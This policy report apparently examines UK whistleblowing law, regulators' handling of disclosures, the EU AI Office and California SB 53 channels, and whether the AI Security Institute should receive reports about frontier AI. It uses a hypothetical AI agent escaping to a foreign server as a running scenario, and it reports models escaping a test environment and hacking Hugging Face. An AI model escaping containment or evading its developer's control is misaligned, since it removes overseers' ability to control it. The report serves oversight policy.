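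Adding the two regulators' totals would count many reports twice. The FCA had passed on 176 of the 257 protected disclosures, and whistleblowers or the PRA had sent another 65 to both regulators. Only 16 stayed with the PRA and the Bank.

Neither annual report gives the average time to close a case, but the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) gives the share of new reports closed by the end of the year. The FCA had closed 46% of that year's 1,131 new reports, up from 19% the year before. Some of those still open had arrived only weeks earlier.

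The mix of outcomes can change quickly. From April to June 2026 the FCA took significant action in 56 cases, almost as many as in the whole previous reporting year, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold*. But the share of closed cases that led to direct action of either kind was almost unchanged at 43%. The rise in significant action might reflect better work, or several long investigations that happened to end together.

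The figures also cannot show whether the FCA was right to take no action on a report, whether it would have found the problem without being told, or whether the whistleblower kept their job.

### The duty to publish

*The Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* require Ofcom and most other prescribed persons to publish a yearly report on workers' disclosures. Each report covers 12 months from 1 April, and the prescribed person must publish it within six months of the end of that period. The report must give the number of disclosures received and the number acted on, summarise the action taken, and explain the prescribed person's functions and objectives and how the disclosures affected its ability to fulfil them. It must not identify the worker, the employer or anyone else the disclosure was about.

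Prescribed persons do not have to publish several things a future whistleblower would want to know: how long they took to deal with disclosures, how many people received a reply, how many allegations proved correct and what happened to the workers. The Regulations set no penalty for a prescribed person that publishes its report late or not at all.

Prescribed persons also count reports in different ways. The Bank gives separate figures for the disclosures it believes were protected and for the others, while the FCA gives one total for all the cases it reviewed as whistleblowing. That total can include reports from relatives, which the Regulations do not cover.

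Ministers, MPs and the auditors of smaller public bodies are exempt from reporting on the disclosures they receive. If the Order named a secretary of state as the recipient for frontier AI, nobody would have to publish how many disclosures arrived. A separate AI regulator would have to report, but might struggle to do so without identifying anyone, since only a few companies build frontier models. The police complaints body in the National Audit Office's study published no whistleblowing figures because its numbers were so small.

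### How well prescribed persons perform

In *Whistleblowing to regulators*, Phillips and Lewis (2013) studied 53 prescribed persons and found that a significant number lacked essential knowledge and skills for the role, and that some were unsure which organisations were on the list.

The National Audit Office was more positive two years later, but it looked closely at only five bodies, namely the FCA, HSE, and the regulators of health and social care, railways and police conduct. It examined their websites and case records, surveyed their staff and interviewed whistleblowers. All five had a central team and set procedures, and 90% of the staff surveyed rated themselves as confident about treating a whistleblower appropriately. The figure was 99% among staff with training and 79% among those without, but only half had received any.

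The Office was less positive about how the five followed up. Within 21 days, HSE finished 62% of all the concerns it received, against a target of 70%. The FCA could not report its performance. None of the five measured whistleblowers' satisfaction directly. One person who reported a concern in January 2014 heard nothing until October. Even so, 74% of the whistleblowers who answered the question said they would report a concern again, mainly because they thought it was right.

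The government later commissioned a broader review, Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), which draws on 67 publications, six focus groups and interviews with 14 whistleblowers, eight employers' representatives and 13 people from prescribed persons. The researchers did this work in late 2023, so the review does not cover the FCA's recent changes. They also tried using a generative AI model to extract information from tribunal judgments, but discarded the results as too inaccurate.

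Some of the literature and representatives of the prescribed persons indicated that prescribed persons generally had the capacity and skill to handle the concerns they received. But their practices varied widely, and some could make it easier for an employer to identify the whistleblower. Large, complex or international cases were difficult because regulators lacked good ways to work together. That could be a serious problem for concern D if the agent had escaped from a London office to a server abroad.

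The review also identified technology as one of several sectors without a specific prescribed person. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence was biased because it came largely from people with complaints, and they drew no overall conclusion about whether the system worked. Anyone can check the gap in the list against the Order, which makes it easier to accept than the accounts of poor treatment.

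Researchers found problems with the completeness, accuracy and consistency of the annual reports, which limited their usefulness. Three sectors accounted for 96% of the qualifying disclosures that prescribed persons reported for 2018 to 2022. The Pensions Regulator dominated the total for financial services, but the researchers doubted the accuracy of its figures. In November 2025 a minister accepted that the whistleblowing framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended", according to Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2025).

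Research by the charity Protect shows why workers need somewhere outside the company to go. The charity, then called Public Concern at Work, studied 1,000 people who contacted its advice line in 2009 and 2010, and found that 60% had received no response from management. The National Audit Office reported that among 1,632 callers in 2012, a third had lost their jobs and more than a fifth had been victimised or disciplined. People whose employers listen have little reason to call an advice line, so these figures probably overstate how often things go badly. They also cover only how employers behaved, so they do not show whether a regulator would have done better.

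### Criticism of the FCA

Whistleblowers who reported to the FCA have criticised it. After a survey of whistleblowers, the FCA promised to explain more fully what it had done with their information, or why it had not acted. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Whistleblowing* notes that the most common reason people gave for going straight to the FCA was that their employer had ignored their complaint. If the FCA did not respond either, these people would be ignored a second time.

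The FCA has also been criticised over confidentiality. Its chair, Ashley Alder, revealed to senior managers the identities of two former FCA employees who had complained about the organisation. An internal review found that he had not followed procedure "to the letter" but had been trying to get their concerns dealt with, according to Brown, in *FCA pledges to 'further strengthen' whistleblowing policy*. The case shows that a senior person can undermine confidentiality even when trying to help, but because the complaints were about the FCA itself, it does not show how the regulator treats workers at the firms it regulates.

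The FCA (2026) told other critics that the allegations were "historic" and that it had since improved. In response to a freedom of information request for proof, it supplied documents that included *Strengthening trust*, an article by its whistleblowing manager (Nicholls, 2025). Nicholls described a reorganised team, more detailed closing letters and quarterly statistics. She also wrote that whistleblowers' information had led to direct action 908 times in 2024/25, more than half of the cases closed. But the FCA later explained that it had closed unusually many cases that year to clear a backlog. Some of the 908 may therefore be older cases, and both the number and the share fell the following year.

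The most serious criticism of the FCA followed the death of Simon Andriesz, a whistleblower who had spent years asking it for protection, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Whistleblower's death leads to day of reckoning for UK regulator*. Law360's *MPs Call For Whistleblower-Handling Probe As AGM Hijacked* reports that a group of MPs called in October 2026 for an independent investigation into how the FCA handles whistleblowers. The FCA is reviewing whether it met its legal duties and followed its own procedures in Andriesz's case. It expects to publish the findings in spring 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FCA Expands Andriesz Whistleblower Review, Sets Spring 2027 Report* (2026).

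Whatever the review finds, most prescribed persons cannot protect whistleblowers from their employers. Some of the whistleblowers Grant Thornton interviewed were surprised to learn this. A new recipient for AI disclosures would need to tell people this when they first make contact, before they decide how much to risk.

### What concern D would require of a recipient

The first requirement is a secure way to receive reports. The engineer's evidence might include instructions for getting dangerous help from a model, so a leak could harm the public as well as the engineer. Removing the engineer's name might not conceal their identity. If only four people could open the log of the agent's escape, a copy of it would show that the source was probably one of them. Intake staff would need the technical knowledge to recognise this risk and describe the evidence without revealing its source.

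The recipient would also need investigators. The FCA's whistleblowing team can pass a report to colleagues who already supervise the firm. A body with a hotline but no AI specialists could do little with a report except forward it.

Those investigators would need legal powers. In one case from 2025/26, reports about a firm's leadership led the FCA to use its power to obtain a review by an independent expert, known as a "skilled person". The FCA can also demand information and restrict what a firm may do. A recipient without such powers would have to rely on what the engineer had sent or ask the company to cooperate. If it suddenly asked for the results of one particular test, the company would realise that somebody had talked.

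Regulators can hide the source of a report by following it up during their routine work. The National Audit Office found that a prescribed person may respond to a concern by adding a subject to its routine inspections, which can leave the whistleblower thinking nothing has happened. Similarly, a body that regularly inspected every frontier developer's containment logs could look for the engineer's evidence without revealing that it had received a report. This would be difficult for a body that contacted companies only when something went wrong.

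Routine inspections would be too slow if the agent were still running on someone else's server. At the time of the National Audit Office's study, HSE would reveal a whistleblower's identity to an employer if necessary to avoid a serious incident. A recipient for AI disclosures would need a policy on such emergencies, and the engineer would need to know that policy before giving their name.

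## Recipients added in 2025 and 2026

Ministers closed several gaps in the list in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 order made the Treasury a recipient for reports about financial sanctions. The 2026 order added the Security Industry Authority (SIA), which licenses security guards, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA).

### Sanctions and the offices that enforce them

Since 26 June 2025, *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2025* has given workers three recipients for reports of sanctions breaches. It added the Treasury for its functions under the law on financial sanctions, which freeze the assets of particular people and organisations. It also widened the Business Secretary's entry to include trade sanctions, which restrict what businesses can supply to particular countries, and the Transport Secretary's to include sanctions on aircraft and shipping.

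The change could help some AI workers. The engineer could tell the Treasury if the company had taken payments from a Russian bank whose assets the UK had frozen, or the Business Secretary if it had supplied software that trade sanctions ban. The escaped agent and the withheld test results in concern D would not normally involve sanctions.

The Treasury enforces financial sanctions through its Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office explained in a memorandum to Parliament. The business department has a similar unit, the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation (OTSI). The 2025 order names "The Treasury" and the secretaries of state rather than these offices, because OFSI and OTSI are not separate legal persons and their officials act in the name of the department or its minister.

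A worker who reports to OFSI is therefore reporting to the Treasury. According to the consultancy Comsure, OFSI's guidance says the amendments will help people who disclose information about financial sanctions to OFSI qualify for employment protection.

With this drafting, ministers could rename OFSI or merge it with OTSI without leaving workers unprotected, as long as the functions stayed with a department on the list. But a worker who searches the Order for OFSI will not find it.

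The Order can also list an office that is part of a department by mentioning it in the minister's entry. The Health Secretary's entry names the minister in the first column, but its description of matters mentions the two agencies that do much of the work, the UK Health Security Agency and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. This gives workers a better idea of where to send a report, but ministers have to amend the entry when an agency changes, as they did in 2022 after the UK Health Security Agency replaced Public Health England.

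The public also learns less when a minister is named, because ministers do not have to publish annual reports on disclosures. It is less clear whether the Treasury is exempt. The government's guidance for prescribed persons, *Whistleblowing*, exempts any "Minister of the Crown", which some Acts define to include the Treasury, but the Order names the Treasury as a department.

### Two regulators that asked to be listed

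The Security Industry Authority (SIA) licenses door supervisors and guards, approves security companies, inspects premises and prosecutes offenders under the Private Security Industry Act 2001. Yet until 2 June 2026, a guard who told the SIA that an employer was using unlicensed staff had to meet the stricter conditions for a wider disclosure.

When ministers laid the 2026 order before Parliament on 1 May, the SIA (2026) welcomed it as a response to "the gap that we have asked to be closed". The industry had also raised the problem. A month later, the SIA's announcement of the change (SIA, 2026) quoted David Ward, founder of the City Security Council, who had discussed the issue with the regulator. He said frontline officers had lacked a trusted and protected way to take concerns directly to the SIA.

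The new entry covers three matters relating to the SIA's functions, according to the SIA's guidance for whistleblowers:

- offences under the 2001 Act
- whether a person or business is "fit and proper" to hold a licence or approval
- conduct that may undermine regulation under the Act.

The second of these lets the SIA receive reports about breaches of other laws. For example, the SIA invites reports in its guidance about security companies that pay less than the National Minimum Wage. The SIA does not enforce wage law, but a company that underpays its guards may not be fit to hold SIA approval.

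The entry is otherwise tied closely to the 2001 Act, so it does not expand when Parliament gives the SIA a new job. The SIA will also enforce Martyn's Law, which requires many public venues to prepare for terrorist attacks. It expects ministers to add this to its remit as a prescribed person when the law takes effect, probably in spring 2027. The Treasury's entry is more flexible. It refers to sanctions regulations made under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, so if ministers make new regulations against another country, the entry will cover the Treasury's functions under them without an amendment.

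The SIA redesigned its online reporting form for the change and published its guidance the day before the order took effect. The guidance wrongly states that a disclosure must be made in good faith, a condition that Parliament removed in 2013. A tribunal can still reduce a whistleblower's compensation by up to 25% for lack of good faith, but cannot refuse protection for that reason. Guards who follow the guidance may conclude that a grudge against their employer disqualifies them from protection.

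The SRA's listing closed a gap in protection for solicitors, who already had a professional duty to report misconduct to it. Howard Kennedy's *SRA to join the prescribed persons list* explains that, before the listing, solicitors who went first to the SRA had to meet extra conditions to be protected. A solicitor could therefore have weaker protection for a report they had a duty to make than for telling a partner at their firm.

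The new protection extends to paralegals, trainees, clerks and agency workers, who may see misconduct but don't have a solicitor's duty to report it. The SRA (2026) says it can accept protected disclosures only about wrongdoing by the people and firms it regulates.

The government updated its public list, *Whistleblowing*, on the day the 2026 order took effect. The update note mentions "some new prescribed persons" and changes to the remits of existing ones, but does not name them. Adding the SIA and SRA does not create a recipient for concerns about AI development. A paralegal could tell the SRA that a solicitor had cited court cases invented by a chatbot, and a guard could tell the SIA that a company had used AI to fake training records. In both cases the regulator would be concerned with the solicitor or the security company, not the model's developer.

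### Reasons for adding a body

The most detailed official explanation of recent additions is the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2022* (2022). That order added seven prescribed persons, changed the remits of six and removed one. The memorandum presents the amendments as keeping the list up to date and describes each change separately, but it gives no general test for deciding who belongs on the list.

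Most of the changes to the list followed a change in responsibilities. The Office for Environmental Protection and its Scottish counterpart joined because they had functions under new environmental laws. The European Securities and Markets Authority left because Brexit had transferred its UK responsibilities to the Financial Conduct Authority. Reports about the environment in Wales moved from the Welsh Ministers to the Natural Resources Body for Wales. Several existing prescribed persons also gained remits for network security, to match roles they already had under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018.

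The Treasury, the SIA and the SRA could each already investigate and penalise wrongdoing before ministers put them on the list. Part 8 of the Policing and Crime Act 2017, which the Treasury's entry mentions, lets the Treasury fine people who break financial sanctions. The business and transport secretaries also had enforcement powers before the 2025 order widened their entries.

Ministers have tended to follow this pattern, but no rule requires it. The 2022 order also added members of the Scottish Parliament, who cannot inspect or fine anyone, to match the position of MPs. The NSPCC is on the list too, although it is not a regulator. Ministers could therefore list a body such as AISI, which has no statutory functions, but the sanctions offices and the SIA would be imperfect precedents.

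### Who asks and who is consulted

The SIA asked to be listed. The department responsible for a subject can also make the order itself, as the technology department did for Ofcom's online safety remit.

The SRA discussed its plan with the business department before seeking a place on the list. Legal Futures' *SRA seeks whistleblowing role as part of SLAPPs action* reports that the SRA's chief executive, Paul Philip, told the board that listing should encourage people to report wrongdoing. The SRA was particularly interested in law firms that helped wealthy clients use lawsuits to silence legitimate critics.

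Consultation is usually limited to the public bodies involved. For the 2022 order, the department informally consulted the bodies concerned and their sponsoring departments, and all agreed to the changes. It held no formal consultation, reasoning that the order created no new powers and no new obligations except the duty to publish annual reports. Employers, workers and whistleblowing charities therefore had no formal opportunity to comment on the wording of the entries. The SIA, however, consulted the charity Protect about its own listing and how to give whistleblowers confidence.

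The government did not produce a full impact assessment for the 2022 or 2025 orders because it expected no significant effect on businesses or public bodies. The 2022 memorandum says that the effect on the public sector would come from disclosures that workers might not have made without the body's listing. The department therefore accepted that listing a body might bring it more reports, but did not estimate how many.

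### How long it takes

The formal steps take weeks, but the wait for a minister to act can be far longer. The SRA decided to seek listing in 2022 and joined the list in June 2026. At least four other orders amended the list in between. The table shows how long five other recipients were legally responsible for a subject before the Order named them for it.

| Recipient | Responsibility | When the law gave it | When it joined the Order | Approximate delay |
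|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online safety | October 2023 | December 2023 | 2 months |
| Business Secretary | Civil penalties for breaching trade sanctions | October 2024 | June 2025 | 8 months |
| Office for Environmental Protection | Public authorities' compliance with environmental law | November 2021 | December 2022 | 13 months |
| Treasury | Civil penalties for breaching financial sanctions | April 2017 | June 2025 | 8 years |
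| SIA | Private security | May 2001 | June 2026 | 25 years |

The short delays all involve powers that Parliament or ministers had only recently created. Officials working on a new law may remember the list more easily than officials responsible for an old one. Five cases cannot prove this, and the dates do not show when the Treasury or the SIA first asked for a place on the list.

Regular reviews of the list can miss large gaps. According to the 2022 memorandum, the government had reviewed the list every year since 2014, except in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. The SIA regulated private security throughout that period, but none of those reviews led to its inclusion. A body that wants to join the list probably cannot rely on the government to notice its absence at the next review.

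### When departments merge or change their names

Ministers also have to correct the Order when government departments are reorganised. The 2022 order gave the Secretary of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy responsibility for reports about network security, in addition to company misconduct and consumer safety. Two months after the order took effect, the Prime Minister split up that department. Its energy work went to a new Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and much of its business work went to a new Department for Business and Trade.

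Ministers dealt with the split through a transfer of functions order, which moves legal responsibilities between ministers and can also amend other legislation, so they did not need a separate whistleblowing order. The amendment notes to *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* record changes that took effect on 3 May 2023. Network security went to the Energy Secretary, and the rest of the old entry went to the Business and Trade Secretary. The transfer order also updated the minister's title in the Health and Safety Executive's entry.

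Regulations that abolish a body can work the same way. On 1 April 2023, regulations removed Health Education England from the Order and added its education and training functions to NHS England's entry. A later example is the change from the Information Commissioner to the Information Commission in September 2026.

The public list can lag behind these changes. The government did not update the ministers' titles until 19 July 2023, eleven weeks after the Order changed. It left Health Education England's contact details on the list until October, more than six months after the body closed. The Treasury did not appear until 30 July 2025, although workers had been able to make protected disclosures to it since 26 June.

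The government sometimes changes the public list before the Order is amended. In November 2025 it removed every reference to Registers of Scotland, the body that keeps Scotland's property records, from the list. As of April 2026 the Order still named the body's head, the Keeper of the Registers of Scotland, for reports about the tax on land and building transactions, so a worker who relied on the list would not have known that the Keeper was still a prescribed person.

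These delays do not change the law, because a tribunal applies the Order rather than the government's summary of it. But a worker choosing where to report is more likely to read the summary. If ministers added a recipient for frontier AI and took five weeks to update the summary, as they did with the Treasury, an engineer with an urgent concern could check it during those weeks and conclude that no such recipient existed.

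## AI-specific recipients in the European Union and California

The European Union and California have each named a recipient for reports about frontier AI. In the EU it is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. In California it is the Attorney General.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office launched an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These people include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

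Workers can report suspected breaches of the AI Act to the EU's AI Office. The office also invites reports about other activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust", so a worker does not need to identify a breach before contacting it.

A report goes through these steps:

1. The worker writes in any official EU language and attaches documents, without giving a name if they prefer.
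2. The AI Office acknowledges the report within seven days. If the case is outside its remit, it can refer it to national authorities.
3. Staff put questions to the worker, who can stay anonymous, through a secure inbox that also shows the report's progress.
4. The AI Office gives feedback within three months, or six in some cases.

Three dedicated staff members receive all reports made through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports AI workers who raise concerns. It praised the channel but said it could not verify the protections in practice. AIWI had advised the AI Office on the channel's policies, so its praise is not independent.

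### When EU protection began

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, applies the Directive to breaches of that Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026. Workers who used the tool before then had to rely on confidentiality, unless their report also concerned a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

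Shortly before that date, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay as 12 or 16 months, depending on the type of system. These rules are separate from the duties on general-purpose models, so the delay should not affect a worker who reports a frontier developer.

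The Directive protects a worker who had reasonable grounds to believe that the reported information was true and showed a breach. If the worker then suffers a detriment, the employer must prove that the detriment was unrelated to the report. Koivula and Koch, in their guide to the Directive for AI workers, explain that it also covers job applicants, suppliers and relatives who might face retaliation. A worker can go public and keep this protection if the authorities fail to respond properly in time.

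National laws put the Directive into effect, and some may be slow to mention the AI Act. Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could refer the case to the AI Office. But they noted that Ireland, which uses prescribed persons like the UK, had not yet named one for AI. Workers there could still report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner.

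### What the AI Office can do with a report

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

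*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the European Commission's "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if these are not enough. A whistleblower's report might therefore lead first to a private conversation with the company.

The AI Office can already follow up on a whistleblower's disclosure without revealing that anyone has made one. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. It could include a question prompted by a whistleblower in a request to every developer, then compare the answer from the company concerned with the whistleblower's documents. A company that gives a misleading answer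 can be fined for that alone.

The escaped agent and the withheld test results in concern D could both involve duties that the AI Office enforces. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and biological incidents among the systemic risks.

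The agent's escape could show that the company had not secured the model or reduced the risk of losing control of it. The company might not have had to report the escape, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as serious injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also does not require the company to give its test results to AISI. But if the company left those results out of its risk assessment, it may have breached the duty to assess the risk.

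Whistleblowers could also tell the AI Office about incidents sooner. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

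The AI Office may struggle to investigate many reports at once. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

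### If the London engineer tells the AI Office

The AI Act applies to developers that sell their models in the EU, wherever they are based (text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the London engineer's company sells its models there, the AI Office could act on the engineer's report. Its powers are less certain if the agent ran on a model that the company had never sold. Some duties begin during development, but Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive protects reports of risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.

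The engineer can use the AI Office's tool from London but would probably not have EU protection from retaliation. According to Koivula and Koch, that protection applies only if EU law governs the worker's professional relationship with the company. An engineer working in London under an Irish contract might qualify, but one with an English contract would have to rely on the *Employment Rights Act 1996*.

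The AI Act makes one part of the UK test easier to meet. Under section 43B of the 1996 Act, a breach of a legal obligation is a relevant failure even if the obligation comes from another country's law. No UK law requires the company to include the withheld results in a risk assessment for frontier AI, but the engineer could report a breach of the EU duty without having to show that the danger was likely to cause harm.

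The UK's list of prescribed persons includes neither the AI Office nor the European Commission, so section 43F cannot protect a report to either. To be protected in the UK, a worker would have to meet the stricter conditions for a wider disclosure, which include persuading a tribunal that the disclosure was reasonable.

The arguments would be much the same as for a report to AISI. The engineer could add that the AI Office has confidentiality rules and power over the company's EU sales, and the company could object that the engineer had sent trade secrets abroad.

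As with AISI, the company could remove this uncertainty by naming the AI Office's tool in its whistleblowing procedure for UK staff.

Reporting anonymously would make retaliation less likely, but it could complicate a later claim. If the company guessed that the engineer had reported it and dismissed them, the engineer would have to reveal the report to the tribunal and show that it was the reason for the dismissal. Keeping the AI Office's acknowledgement would help.

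### Who can report what in California

California's rules come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the Governor signed in September 2025. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell:

- the Attorney General, including through an existing whistleblower hotline
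- a federal authority
- a person at the company with authority over them
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

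Other employees have narrower protection. California's general whistleblowing law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency, but it does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that contractors normally have neither kind of protection, although companies often hire them to test models for weaknesses.

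Earlier drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors and board members. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that legislators narrowed the wording in early September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the outlet that wider protection could have led more people to misuse it and expose trade secrets. The outlet overstates the problem when it says SB 53 gives no protection before harm occurs, since a danger can be specific and substantial before anyone is hurt. But the high threshold is a fair criticism, because an employee who expected an accident to kill 20 people could not rely on the catastrophic risk rule.

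### Concern D in San Francisco

The engineer might have a colleague on the company's safety team in San Francisco. The agent's escape fits the description of a model evading its developer's control, but the colleague would also need reasonable cause to believe that the escape posed a danger on the scale SB 53 requires. If the agent had only copied itself to a rented server, whether the colleague had such cause might depend on what the agent had done in earlier tests.

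The withheld results could be easier to report in California. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model, and it must follow its published safety framework. If the developer promised in that framework to share test results with AISI, withholding them could break California law, even though no UK law requires the company to share them.

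SB 53 would not protect the engineer in London, because it applies only where California employment law governs the employee's contract. California's Attorney General is not on the UK's list either, so telling that office would also be a wider disclosure.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million each time a large developer breaches SB 53's transparency rules. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a report shows a catastrophic risk but no breach. The Attorney General may pass an employee's report to other state agencies or the federal government.

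An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court for an immediate order against the company. Once the employee proves that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. The separate government penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, which would hardly deter a large AI company.

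It is too early to know how often employees use these provisions, because the Attorney General's first annual report on their disclosures is not due until 2027. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an independent evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article co-written by AIWI's founder, reports that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. It is unclear whether any of them had made a disclosure that SB 53 could protect. SB 53 does not name independent evaluators as recipients, so it may not protect an employee who reports a catastrophic risk to one.

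### Comparing the two recipients

| | EU AI Office | California Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, contractors and others whose work relationship comes under EU law | Safety staff for catastrophic risks, and any employee for breaches of law |
| Duties the recipient can enforce | Assessing and reducing systemic risks, securing models, reporting serious incidents | Publishing and following a safety framework, reporting critical incidents, making truthful statements about risk |
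| Report of a danger that breaks no law | The AI Office accepts it, but the Directive may not protect the worker | SB 53 protects safety staff if the risk is catastrophic, but the Attorney General may be unable to act |
| Time limit for feedback | Three months, or six in some cases | None in SB 53 |

The AI Office and California's Attorney General can both penalise a company if a report shows that it broke certain duties. The duties that the AI Office enforces fit concern D better, because they require a company to reduce the risk. SB 53 mostly requires a company to publish and follow its own safety plan, so the Attorney General's power depends partly on what the company promised.

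UK law covers a wider range of dangers than SB 53. Section 43B applies to a danger to any individual's health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths and no list of ways a model might cause them. An engineer in London could therefore make a qualifying disclosure about a risk too small for SB 53, but would have no AI-specific recipient for it.

### AIWI's recommendations

AIWI published its advice to legislators in July 2026. In Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, the authors recommend letting workers report confidentially and anonymously to the Attorney General, relevant agencies, law enforcement and members of Congress. They also recommend that any agency receiving AI disclosures should:

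- have technical AI experts, or ready access to them
- acknowledge reports and give substantive feedback by fixed deadlines, for which they cite the Directive's seven days and three months
- regularly publish the number of cases, their outcomes and how long they took.

AIWI campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection, and both authors advised on the AI Office's channel, so their recommendations are not a neutral assessment. They wrote the guide for US law and, for example, advise against protecting disclosures to the public because there is no US precedent for it. UK law already allows such disclosures on strict conditions.

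Ganz and Koch's advice on agencies is easier to apply in the UK. They consider an agency with the power to act on disclosures to be as important as whistleblower protections. The 1996 Act does not require a prescribed person to have technical experts or to reply by a deadline, so adding an AI recipient to the list would not guarantee either.

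## Whether the AI Security Institute should be prescribed

Ministers could add the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the list of prescribed persons without a new Act. Deciding whether they should is harder, because AISI knows more about testing frontier models than any body now on the list but cannot make a company hand over logs or answer questions.

### What AISI is

Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the tasks of testing advanced models, carrying out safety research, and helping governments, companies and researchers share information voluntarily. The government wrote that AISI "is not a regulator", would not declare any model safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

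In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the team concentrated on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and did not focus on freedom of speech or bias. He presented these as the priorities it had always had, which is hard to reconcile with the founding paper's inclusion of biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the likely subjects of early tests. Kyle could make the change without legislation because no Act had ever set AISI's remit.

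Ministers have said they would give AISI a basis in law. In November 2024 Kyle said a bill would turn it into an arm's-length body, which would have made it more independent of his department. The campaign group ControlAI writes that the government also promised AISI a statutory footing in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations on AI policy. ControlAI wants a regulator that licenses frontier developers, so it has an interest in treating the promise as a first step. Parliament had not passed such an Act by December 2026.

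### Access that depends on consent

AISI tests models before release only when developers agree to it. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in the UK that only the US government would review frontier AI in future.

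Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until US officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The US government dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But Narayan added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

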